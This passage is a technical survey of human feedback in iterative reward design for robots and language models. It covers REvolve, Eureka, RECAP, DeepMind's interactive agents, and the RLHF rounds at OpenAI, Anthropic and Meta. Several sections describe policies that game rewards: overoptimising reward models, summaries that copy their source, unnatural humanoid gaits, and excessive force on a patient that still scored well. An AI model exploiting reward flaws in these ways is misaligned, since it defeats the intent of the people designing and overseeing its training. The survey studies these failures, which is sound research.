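One result shows how far the function can be from what a passenger would want. The researchers used the best driving reward to train a new car in an environment with heavier traffic. The car lasted 135 steps out of 1,000 on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Their fitness scores were 0.68 and 0.75. A function that puts those two drives so close together evidently gives little weight to how long the car survives. (The same reward still did better there than Eureka's, with 99 steps, and the expert's, with 71.)

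All the results come from two random seeds, meaning two runs that differ only in their random choices, because training was expensive. If REvolve were only as good as a given rival, it would still beat that rival in both runs a quarter of the time by luck. It would win five runs out of five only about 3 per cent of the time. REvolve's lead in all three tasks makes luck a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but two runs are too few to measure how much results vary between searches or how often a search fails outright. More judges in the final ranking wouldn't have helped with this, because they compared only the best policy from each method.

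### What a search costs

Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, making 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. The search trained 16 policies per generation, or 112 in total, so there were 12.5 comparisons per policy.

Most of the search time goes into training. One generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, so seven generations took about 350 hours, or 5,600 GPU-hours. The humanoid and hand tasks took about 24 hours a generation, or 168 hours for a full search. A second seed doubles these figures.

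Judging takes little time compared with training. If the judges watch the two clips of a pair one after the other, a pair takes 60 to 80 seconds and one person's 20 pairs take less than half an hour. All 1,400 pairs take 23 to 31 hours to watch, spread over about two weeks of training for the driving task and one week for each of the others. Stopping the driving search at generation 5 would have saved 100 hours of training and 400 comparisons, but a team can't be sure that progress has levelled off until it has run further generations.

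REvolve's final reward is code that people can read, which is a stronger argument for the method than the claim that learning a reward model would require far more human data. Hazra and colleagues make that claim and mention a dataset of 650,000 video clips as a reference, but that dataset is for classifying videos, and Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 comparisons per task.

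### How comments enter in Eureka and Text2Reward

Eureka, the baseline in these experiments, originally used no human feedback. In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and had it write 16 reward functions per iteration for five iterations. The function that scored highest on the benchmark's own fitness measure in each iteration became the basis of the next 16. GPT-4 also received an automatic report, called a reward reflection, listing the values of every reward component at several points during training, because it cannot tell from a single score which component is at fault. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the score, without the component values, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. The full method beat expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

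In one experiment, a person watched a humanoid learning to run and wrote the reflection in place of the automatic report, describing what the behaviour should look like and what to correct. Twenty people who were new to the project then compared this humanoid with one trained on the best automatically designed reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower, and Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. The experiment covered only one task and one series of comments, but in it the fitness score and people's preferences disagreed.

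In a written comment, a reviewer can raise a point that no one foresaw, such as an odd swing of the left arm, which a form with fixed boxes can't record. But one person's comments reflect that person's taste, and REvolve's boxes are easier to combine across ten judges.

Text2Reward, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, gives people less to choose from than REvolve does. According to Hazra and colleagues, its language model writes one reward function per iteration, revises it with human feedback and checks whether the result is better than the previous one. If the first reward function has the wrong structure, the search therefore has no alternative. Eureka generates more candidates but keeps only one.

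Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, identify another weakness in Eureka. Each iteration builds on the best function from the previous iteration, even if all 16 functions in that iteration were worse than the earlier winner. A stored population protects against this. In the REvolve experiments, Eureka with human feedback scored 76, 29 and 72 Elo points lower than REvolve. Because both had the same number of policies and the same kind of comments, these gaps are the best available estimate of what the population adds.

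### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

A reward designed by trial and error, whether by a person or a language model, may work well only with the learning algorithm and settings used to test it, because the designer tests every version with the same ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of settings.

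The researchers measured this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step there is a 10 per cent chance that it becomes thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tried 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how well the resulting agents achieved the real goal. When they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the weight given to future rewards, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones.

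They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this world. Of these, 68 per cent overfit the reward function to their chosen algorithm and settings, and 53 per cent wrote one whose best possible policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to assign rewards according to how good each situation was, while the algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

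An invented example shows how a reward can go wrong even when each number in it looks reasonable. Suppose the agent gets 1 for any step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 per step. If the food is six moves away, an agent that goes there eats for about 10 steps, walks back hungry and thirsty for 6, and then walks out again for 6, hungry but not thirsty. It collects roughly 10 − 6 + 3 = 7 points in 22 steps, or 0.32 per step, which is less than the agent that never eats.

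REvolve's search could overfit in the same way, since it tests every reward function for a task with one algorithm and one group of settings. Hazra and colleagues retrained their best driving reward in two new environments, where it still outperformed the alternatives, but they used the same learning algorithm, so this test addresses only part of the risk. The problem is minor for a team that wants a single good policy, because the search produces the policy along with the reward. It becomes serious when someone uses the published reward code to train a different system. The frozen Atari reward models failed in a comparable way when Ibarz and colleagues used them to train new agents.

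### What later methods keep of human review

Most later work has kept the evolutionary search but removed the human feedback. Chang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call REvolve's human feedback costly and aim for a fully automatic method. Their method, R²E, assigns the language model three roles: an Explorer that proposes unusual reward functions, a Guardian that makes cautious repairs, and an Evolver that combines successful functions. A shared pool stores the five best functions found so far, selected by the benchmark's own measure of success instead of by human judges as in REvolve.

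On six robot tasks, R²E averaged 2.49 and REvolve 1.85, on a scale where the expert-written reward scores 1. Chang and colleagues used REvolve's Auto version because they wanted to compare automatic methods, so the result doesn't show whether human review is worth the effort. Comparing the methods this way also means assuming that the benchmark's measure is right, an assumption REvolve was designed to avoid.

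R²E offers better evidence on the number of rounds. In a task where a robot hand handles a pen, the success rate was 39 per cent after one iteration of 16 candidates, 90 per cent after five and 92 per cent after seven. Progress in two other tasks also levelled off, close to the point where REvolve stopped improving. Five iterations of 24 candidates did slightly better in all three tasks than seven iterations of 16, for a similar number of trained policies (120 against 112). These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If they are real, a team with human judges could stop for review less often and show them more candidates each time.

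*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, suggests why the later rounds add so little. Most of these reward functions are weighted sums, and after the first few iterations the language model mainly adjusts the weights. The study compared six published methods under equal training budgets and found REvolve the strongest in three of four task groups. However, it classes REvolve among the methods that grade policies by benchmark score, so this result again concerns the search rather than human judgement.

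Other projects replace the judges' comments with automated feedback. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a program diagnoses how the trained policy failed and passes the diagnosis to the language model for the next rewrite. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes RDA, in which a model analyses videos of the policy, much as REvolve's judges did. The survey also covers ways to avoid full training runs, such as testing a reward function in a short run first. This saves most of the computation but works only if the short run ranks the candidates in the same order as a long one would.

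*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, keeps human review as an optional step in which a person writes comments on the trained agent before the next iteration. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model that can interpret images first picks the best policy, and the person comments only on that one. This takes far less human time than 200 comparisons per generation, but the person never sees the policies the model rejects.

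The same study gives a reason to keep people involved. Two of its authors watched clips of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Nine policies for walking and crawling humanoids earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted humanoid that hopped facing backwards earned about as much. Human judges in a loop like REvolve's would have marked such behaviour down in the first generation.

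Video has its own limits, though, such as not showing force clearly. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters' judgements of whether a task was complete agreed well with the benchmark for simple object handling (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for tasks with patients (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). The study recommends that models judging from video also receive relevant measurements, such as speed when the task is about speed. People reviewing a robot that touches patients would likewise need to see the contact force next to each clip.

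## Human review of embodied agents in simulation and on real robots

Judges could compare two of REvolve's driving clips because both cars were attempting the same task. Comparing recordings is much harder when people choose the task as they go. If one recording shows an agent fetching a toy and counting lamps, and another shows it building a tower, judges can't sensibly say which is better. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team met this problem with agents that follow instructions and answer questions in a simulated house. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team solved it by comparing moments within a single recording.

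### Marking progress and failure

The team started with recordings of two people in the house. One, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and the other, the solver, responded. The team trained a first agent to imitate the solvers, and people then played the setter with this agent in five-minute sessions. In some sessions, a second person watched, took control when the agent failed, finished the task and handed control back.

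Raters later watched the recordings and marked moments when the solver moved towards or away from its current goal. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room earned a negative one. Raters made about 14 marks per episode, for a total of 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes. Most episodes had only one rater, so there was usually no second set of marks to help catch mistakes.

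### Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling

The reward model takes in everything the solver has seen and heard up to a given moment and outputs a number called the utility, U. Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling treats a positive mark between two moments as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. It then applies the usual formula:

P(later moment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(earlier) − U(later))).

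Suppose the agent picks up the duck at 10 seconds (marked positive), enters the bedroom at 20 (positive) and drops the duck on the floor at 30 (negative). One positive mark falls between 5 and 15 seconds, so training pushes U(15) above U(5). Training also pushes U(35) below U(25), because the drop falls between them. The team left out pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them, such as 15 and 35 seconds. If no mark falls between two moments, training pulls their utilities together.

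The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility. If the fitted utilities at 5, 15, 25 and 35 seconds are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, the agent receives 1 for the pickup, 1 for entering the bedroom and −1.5 for the drop. The rewards total 0.5, the last utility minus the first. An agent therefore gains little by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, as long as the utility falls back with each drop. The team also tried training a model to predict the marks and using its predictions directly as rewards, but this produced significantly worse agents.

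The method depends on raters recognising progress. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid a step that raters have often marked as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach a later goal. For example, it might not take other toys off a full shelf to make room for the duck.

### Results in live interaction

Reinforcement learning needs more practice than people can supply live. The team therefore recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's part while the new agent acted freely. A replayed setter cannot answer clarifying questions, which limits what the agent can learn about conversation. The team continued imitation training alongside reinforcement learning to keep the agent's behaviour close to people's.

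In the final test, people gave the agent instructions for five minutes and judged whether the interaction had succeeded. The new agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time. Abramson and colleagues give this as 92 per cent of the human rate in some places and 93 per cent in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse, but its live success rate appears only in a chart. In a scripted test of placing one object next to another, the new agent succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, which had stopped improving with further imitation training.

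The team also trained agents on rewards written as code for six scripted tests. These agents did well on those tests but poorly on 162 situations from recordings in which people had tried to challenge the agent. A program can check whether a ball is next to a box, but people's requests were so varied that skill at six such checks didn't carry over.

### Two rounds of tower building

The main experiment used one round of reward modelling. To test whether the cycle could be repeated, the team ran two rounds on a single task, building towers. In the first round, people asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes. The team trained a reward model on the marks from those episodes, then used it to train a new agent. People then interacted with the new agent in another 66,000 episodes. The team trained a second reward model on both sets of marks and used it to train the second-round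 agent. The second reward model and the second-round agent both started again from the imitation agent's weights.

Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored higher than human players on this task. However, the second reward model was trained on marks from 121,000 episodes and the first on marks from only 55,000, so the second might have been better even if all the episodes had shown the first agent. The test of early-only feedback by Christiano and colleagues is better evidence about timing because its budgets were nearly equal.

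Abramson and colleagues call the tower experiment a proof of concept. They leave open how much data each round needs and how best to alternate training with interaction. They expect new marks to remain necessary because of distribution shift, which would require a lot of human labor at this scale. If the tower episodes lasted five minutes like the others, people spent about 10,000 hours giving instructions over the two rounds, not counting time spent marking.

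### RECAP on real robots

A physical robot can't make 55,000 attempts in a round. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a few hundred per round to improve π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model. This type of model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the training method RECAP in *π\*0.6*.

The researchers first train the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of one target task. In each round that follows, robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The researchers then refit a value function, a second network that predicts how many steps remain until the task is done, and use it to retrain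 the policy.

The value function is needed because the label comes only at the end of an attempt, while the decisive mistake may have come much earlier. *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own summary of the work, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. When the robot makes the bad grasp, a good value function would predict more remaining steps than it did before.

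The method scores an action by its advantage, which compares the progress that followed with what the value function had predicted. In this loop, it is the reward over the next 50 steps, plus the predicted value at the end of them, minus the predicted value at the start. Every step costs 1 point. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps, a value of −1,000. If it predicts 900 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it still predicts 980, the advantage is −50 − 980 + 1,000 = −30. (The real system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

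The policy learns from both good and bad actions, each with a text label marking its advantage as positive or negative. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, which prompts the kind of action that led to faster progress in training. The researchers usually set the advantage threshold so that about 40 per cent of the new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10 per cent. They labelled every human correction positive because they assumed that experts correct well.

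### A fixed reward with human labels

In RECAP, the reward is 0 at the last step of a success, a large penalty at the last step of a failure and −1 at every other step, for every task and in every round. People decide which attempts count as successes, but they do not revise this formula. The value function changes from round to round, but it predicts this fixed reward. In DeepMind's loop, by contrast, new marks changed the reward itself.

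Raters check each attempt against several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and the researchers combine the answers into one label. By making the criteria stricter, the researchers can change which behaviour is rewarded, and so what the robot learns, while keeping the same reward formula.

In one experiment, researchers laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The paper's main text describes 600 attempts per round without any corrections, but an appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections, so it is unclear whether outcome labels alone removed the fault.

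A single label also loses information. A box with one dented corner and a crushed box may both count as failures, and the formula treats them the same. If reviewers wanted the robot to fold more gently, even if that made it slower, they could only label the rough attempts as failures, because the formula doesn't let them adjust the balance between gentleness and speed.

### What the rounds achieved

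The table compares the final policies with policies trained on demonstrations of the same task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task and time limit | Rounds | Attempts per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 2 | 300 autonomous | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
| Box assembly, 600 s | 2 | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections | Throughput fell, then doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
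| Double espresso, 200 s | 1 | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | Not stated | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections (total) | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

In box assembly, throughput dropped after the first round although the success rate had risen, so a team that measured only speed might have stopped training there. Amin and colleagues say that such a long task needs more data. In *π\*0.6*, the peer-reviewed version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that throughput doubled during the second round. If they counted from the low point after round one, the gain over the starting policy was less than twofold. The 2025 appendix also describes the 600 attempts in each round as demonstrations. If they were, some of the improvement came from imitating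 people.

Corrections and autonomous practice seem to help with different things. An expert can rescue a robot from a large mistake, but has to notice it in time, and taking over disrupts the attempt. In the T-shirt task, the robot became nearly as fast as the expert, which made corrections hard to give. The 2026 version adds a test in which a policy trained without autonomous attempts did worse on this task. That supports the case for practice, but both versions say the T-shirt rounds included no corrections, so it isn't clear which corrections the weaker policy learned from.

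In every round, the researchers restarted the policy and the value function from their pretrained versions and trained them on all the data collected so far for the task. They found this useful for avoiding drift, presumably in both the policy's behaviour and the value function's predictions, but did not report a comparison with continuing from the previous round. DeepMind's team had also restarted its networks in the tower experiment, so neither project shows the effect of carrying a robot's learned behaviour from one round into the next.

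### Resets, supervision and wear

Computing is a modest part of the cost. Amin and colleagues report using an average of about 200 H100 GPU-hours per round, with a range of 20 to 520. One generation of REvolve's driving task took 800 GPU-hours, though on older chips.

The robots' time is harder to reduce, because each robot makes one attempt at a time, while engineers can run many copies of a simulation at once. If all 960 attempts in a round of box assembly lasted the full 600 seconds, they would take 160 robot-hours, or about 53 hours on the three robots Amin and colleagues used. An expert who watched the 360 attempts with corrections in full would need up to 60 hours. The expert has to watch in real time because they may have to take over a moving arm, whereas DeepMind's raters could skim a recording.

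After each attempt, someone has to reset the scene, for example by crumpling the shirt again or fetching another flat box. At one minute each, 960 resets would add 16 hours of work per round. Comparing two attempts fairly also requires resetting the scene to nearly the same starting position, which Abramson and colleagues note can be difficult or tedious with a robot. Outcome labels and marks within one recording avoid this problem.

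Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HELP* that each trial also wears down the hardware. They regard human labour as the central bottleneck in repeated rounds, and organised their system so that two people could supervise twelve robots. One stays at a remote-control station and only takes over robots and demonstrates recoveries. The other walks the floor, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes, preferably to situations where the policy often fails. The floor operator has about five minutes an hour for each robot, so brief faults could easily go unnoticed.

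To get more from each hour of supervision, Zhai and colleagues trained a model to cut recordings of autonomous attempts into segments. It keeps the segments that show progress or recovery and drops those that show idling or lead to failure. With the same amount of human correction, training on both the corrections and the selected segments raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone. Across four tasks, the final policies succeeded 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

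### Repeated rounds in 2026

Several projects in 2026 adopted loops like RECAP's. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the method to humanoid robots in shops and also restarts both networks from pretrained versions in every round. *ROVE* (2026), another project on humanoids, adds new attempts and human interventions each round. It cuts the learning rate to a tenth after the first round, which also limits how far later rounds can move the policy.

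*ROVE* treats corrections differently from RECAP. According to Zhai and colleagues, it assumes that human interventions are imperfect and prioritises the most valuable behaviour in the recordings. If an operator fumbles a takeover, RECAP labels the fumble as positive and the policy learns from it. This matters for humanoids, which are presumably harder to steer remotely than a pair of fixed arms.

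Other projects automate some of the corrections. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), the system separates successful attempts from failed ones, refits its value model on all the data, and uses that model and a learned simulator to work out what the robot should have done in the failed attempts. This saves an expert's time, but any error in the value model can end up in the corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses an automated agent to detect when a robot is stuck and guide it back. In five tasks on a real arm, this reduced human interventions by 57 per cent compared with HiL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on people to step in, and average success rose by 8.6 per cent. The intervention figure includes only the steps on which a person controlled the arm, not the time people spent watching and resetting.

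People still judge outcomes in some of the newest work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), a study of 96 robots, includes for comparison a single-robot method that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In that method, operators label every outcome. They also step in during the difficult parts of 5 to 10 attempts, then go back to only labelling until the robot needs help again.

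## Human preferences collected in batches for language models

A language model can write thousands of replies in the minutes a robot takes to fold a shirt, and nothing has to be reset between attempts, so human judgement becomes the slow part of training. Researchers at OpenAI first tried to avoid the wait by having people judge text while training ran. A year later they had switched to collecting judgements in batches, and Anthropic and Meta later trained their chatbots in rounds.

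### Live labelling at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a given style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. In the other two, it had to summarize Reddit posts or news articles.

Labellers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The reward model extended the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, so the probability that an output is picked is exp(r), where r is its reward, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. If the rewards are equal, each output has a 25 per cent chance of being picked, and an output whose reward is 1 higher than each of the other three has about a 48 per cent chance.

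In the live version, which the researchers called online, people judged the current policy's outputs throughout training. Training ran for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one output. Before episode n, the system needed this many labels:

labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²),

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N the final total. Halfway through, the last factor is 0.75, so three-quarters of the later labels had to be in by then. If labels fell short, training paused. The system refitted the reward model 19 times during the run, each time starting again from the original language model and using every label so far.

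The researchers also trained policies with one-off data, for which people judged only the original model's outputs. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, these policies did as well as the live versions. On the summaries, with 60,000 labels each, labellers preferred the live version for 64 per cent of Reddit posts (71 per cent according to the paper's introduction) and 65 per cent of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that fresh labels may have mattered less for the style tasks because those tasks needed so few labels.

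The lead of live over one-off data on summaries is weaker evidence than it looks. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 live labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between training runs were probably large, perhaps nearly as large as the lead itself.

### Trouble with the labels

The labellers also rewarded copying, which the researchers had not intended. The policy trained with 60,000 live labels copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. A labeller can also check for copying much faster than for quality. Fresh labels could not correct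 the copying, because the labellers approved of it, much as the contractors in the Atari experiments approved of hitting the ball.

Ziegler and colleagues partly blame live labelling, which made quality hard to control. Scale AI mixed test questions with known answers into each freelancer's work, but by the time someone failed them, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers. The test questions also used outputs from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as the policy changed. The researchers often noticed a decline in label quality only after a run had finished.

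Disagreement made bad work harder to spot. Two of the researchers picked the same output about 60 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 25 per cent, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40 per cent of the time. In an earlier version of the task, labellers gave marks from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training as the labellers adjusted to the changing outputs.

The software was also fragile. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training all ran together, so a bug in one broke the whole run, and engineers often had to turn off live collection to find it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the right compromise was to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model frozen while the policy trained.

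### The sign error

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the outputs that people liked least. Reversing the full reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), usually produces gibberish, because it turns the KL penalty into a bonus for text that the original model would never write. But this bug also reversed the sign of the penalty separately, which cancelled the first reversal for that term, so training maximised −r − β log(π/π_ref). Training therefore pushed the policy towards the lowest r, while the penalty kept its output in natural English.

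The task was to write cheerful continuations, and the instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

More labels would not have helped, because a reward model that recognised explicit text perfectly would only have given the reversed training a clearer target. Ziegler and colleagues propose letting any labeller stop a run, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Collecting labels in batches does not remove the danger, since a policy can also go wrong overnight between batches. A person or an automatic alarm has to check samples during training.

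### Batches and closer contact with labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, carried out the plan for batches on Reddit posts, using models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. After each large batch, they retrained the reward model on all labels collected so far and sampled the next batch from a mixture of old and new policies.

The rounds were irregular. According to the paper's appendix, the reward models were fitted to about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and finally 65,000 comparisons. Less than a quarter of the final set involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest compared summaries written by people, summaries from models that imitated them, and samples that an earlier reward model had scored highest out of several. Stiennon and colleagues say they chose what to sample based on what seemed best at the time, and that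 a simpler, more systematic schedule would probably work as well.

The researchers gave labeller quality much more attention than in 2019. They first did many comparisons themselves and drafted instructions from their disagreements. New labellers went through paid training, where for some pairs they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare answers. Labellers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, and could ask about difficult cases in a chat room or on a video call.

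On the pairs that researchers had checked most, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 per cent here, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. Agreement ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs (two summaries from the same trained policy) to about 85 per cent for the best labellers on the easiest pairs.

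This is a problem for training in rounds because, as policies improve, more of the pairs are hard and each label gives the reward model less information. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually collected one label on each of three pairs rather than three labels on one pair. Filtering the data mostly made the reward model worse. Excluding labellers with poor agreement, for example, did not help.

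The team also checked whether the judges' standards drifted. Most batches included comparisons between summaries written by people and summaries from a model trained only to imitate them, and the judges' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. However, the team replaced the imitation model several times, so comparisons across the whole project are less exact.

One experiment showed why training could not rely on a single reward model indefinitely. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, allowing some to move further from the starting point than others, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people. As the policies moved further, the quality of their summaries rose and then fell, until people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly. This experiment used human judgements to measure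 overoptimisation, whereas Gao and colleagues later used a model as the judge.

After a correction for length, labellers preferred the largest policy's summaries to those written by people about 65 per cent of the time. It is unclear how much of this came from collecting preferences in batches, because the models were also larger, the labellers were better trained, and every policy started from a model that already imitated human summaries. In 2019, that last change alone had cut copying of whole Reddit sentences from 71 to 6 per cent. The new procedure also took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the largest policy took about 320 GPU-days.

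### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the loop on a nearly fixed schedule. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and at every turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The comparisons were collected in three stages.

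| Stage | What the crowdworkers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if its prompt contained examples of good assistance | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, usually showing the best of 16 replies according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies from reinforcement learning, updated about weekly for some five weeks | 22,000 | None |

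In each round of the online stage, the team added the crowdworkers' new comparisons to the old ones and retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch. To keep the comparisons varied, it used several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

The team introduced these rounds to address the weakness of reward models at high scores that Chaudhari and colleagues describe. A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each reply. For example, when it gives one reply in a pair an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, people should choose that reply 80 per cent of the time. The helpfulness model was very well calibrated on ordinary held-out comparisons, but when both replies had high scores, it was less accurate at predicting which one people preferred.

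Bai and colleagues name three possible causes: the data contain too few good replies, good replies are harder to tell apart, and two replies with high scores usually have similar scores. The third is not a fault in the model, since predictions made with 55 per cent confidence should be wrong 45 per cent of the time. Of the other two, new rounds can remedy only the shortage of good replies.

A second experiment gave clearer evidence of overoptimisation. The team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model rated the policy higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy was exploiting mistakes that only the first model made. The overoptimisation may have been worse than this test showed, because two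 models trained on the same kind of data can share mistakes.

The KL penalty offered little protection. Its coefficient β was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the policy's reward. Bai and colleagues say the penalty may have been unnecessary.

### Testing the value of new data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the first two stages alone. But the online policies had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. It trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 base comparisons for helpfulness and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

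This rules out the amount of data and the training settings as explanations. It does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needed only one earlier reward model. A policy trained on equal parts of the first two stages would have shown what the online data added. Bai and colleagues also did not keep the same crowdworkers throughout. They expect that the workers' quality improved, so the later comparisons may have been better partly for that reason.

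The final reward model predicted 74 per cent of held-out comparisons from the base stage, 70 per cent from rejection sampling and 67 per cent from the online stage. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that replies had improved and become harder to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern in how often their labellers agreed.

New rounds also don't fix faults that come from the question people answer. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. In the harmfulness conversations, people had chosen the worse of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely showed a thoughtful reply to a difficult request. More comparisons of the same kind would have had the same limitation. The team partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended that others ask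 people to choose the better reply instead.

### The successive versions of Llama 2

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, which would average about 100,000 comparisons each. Anthropic's online stage had averaged about 4,400 comparisons a week.

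Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta used these grades in the Bradley–Terry fit by subtracting a margin from the difference between the two rewards, with a larger margin for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1, for instance, a preferred reply whose reward is 1 point higher counts as tied, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict.

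Meta collected comparisons of the newest model's replies before training each new version, to limit distribution shift. It held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. The reward models' accuracy rose as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the end. The final helpfulness model predicted 63 per cent of the held-out helpfulness choices. It predicted 81 per cent where annotators had called one reply significantly better, but only 55 per cent where the difference was negligible. Because these tests pool early and late batches, the averages do not show how well the model judged the newest replies.

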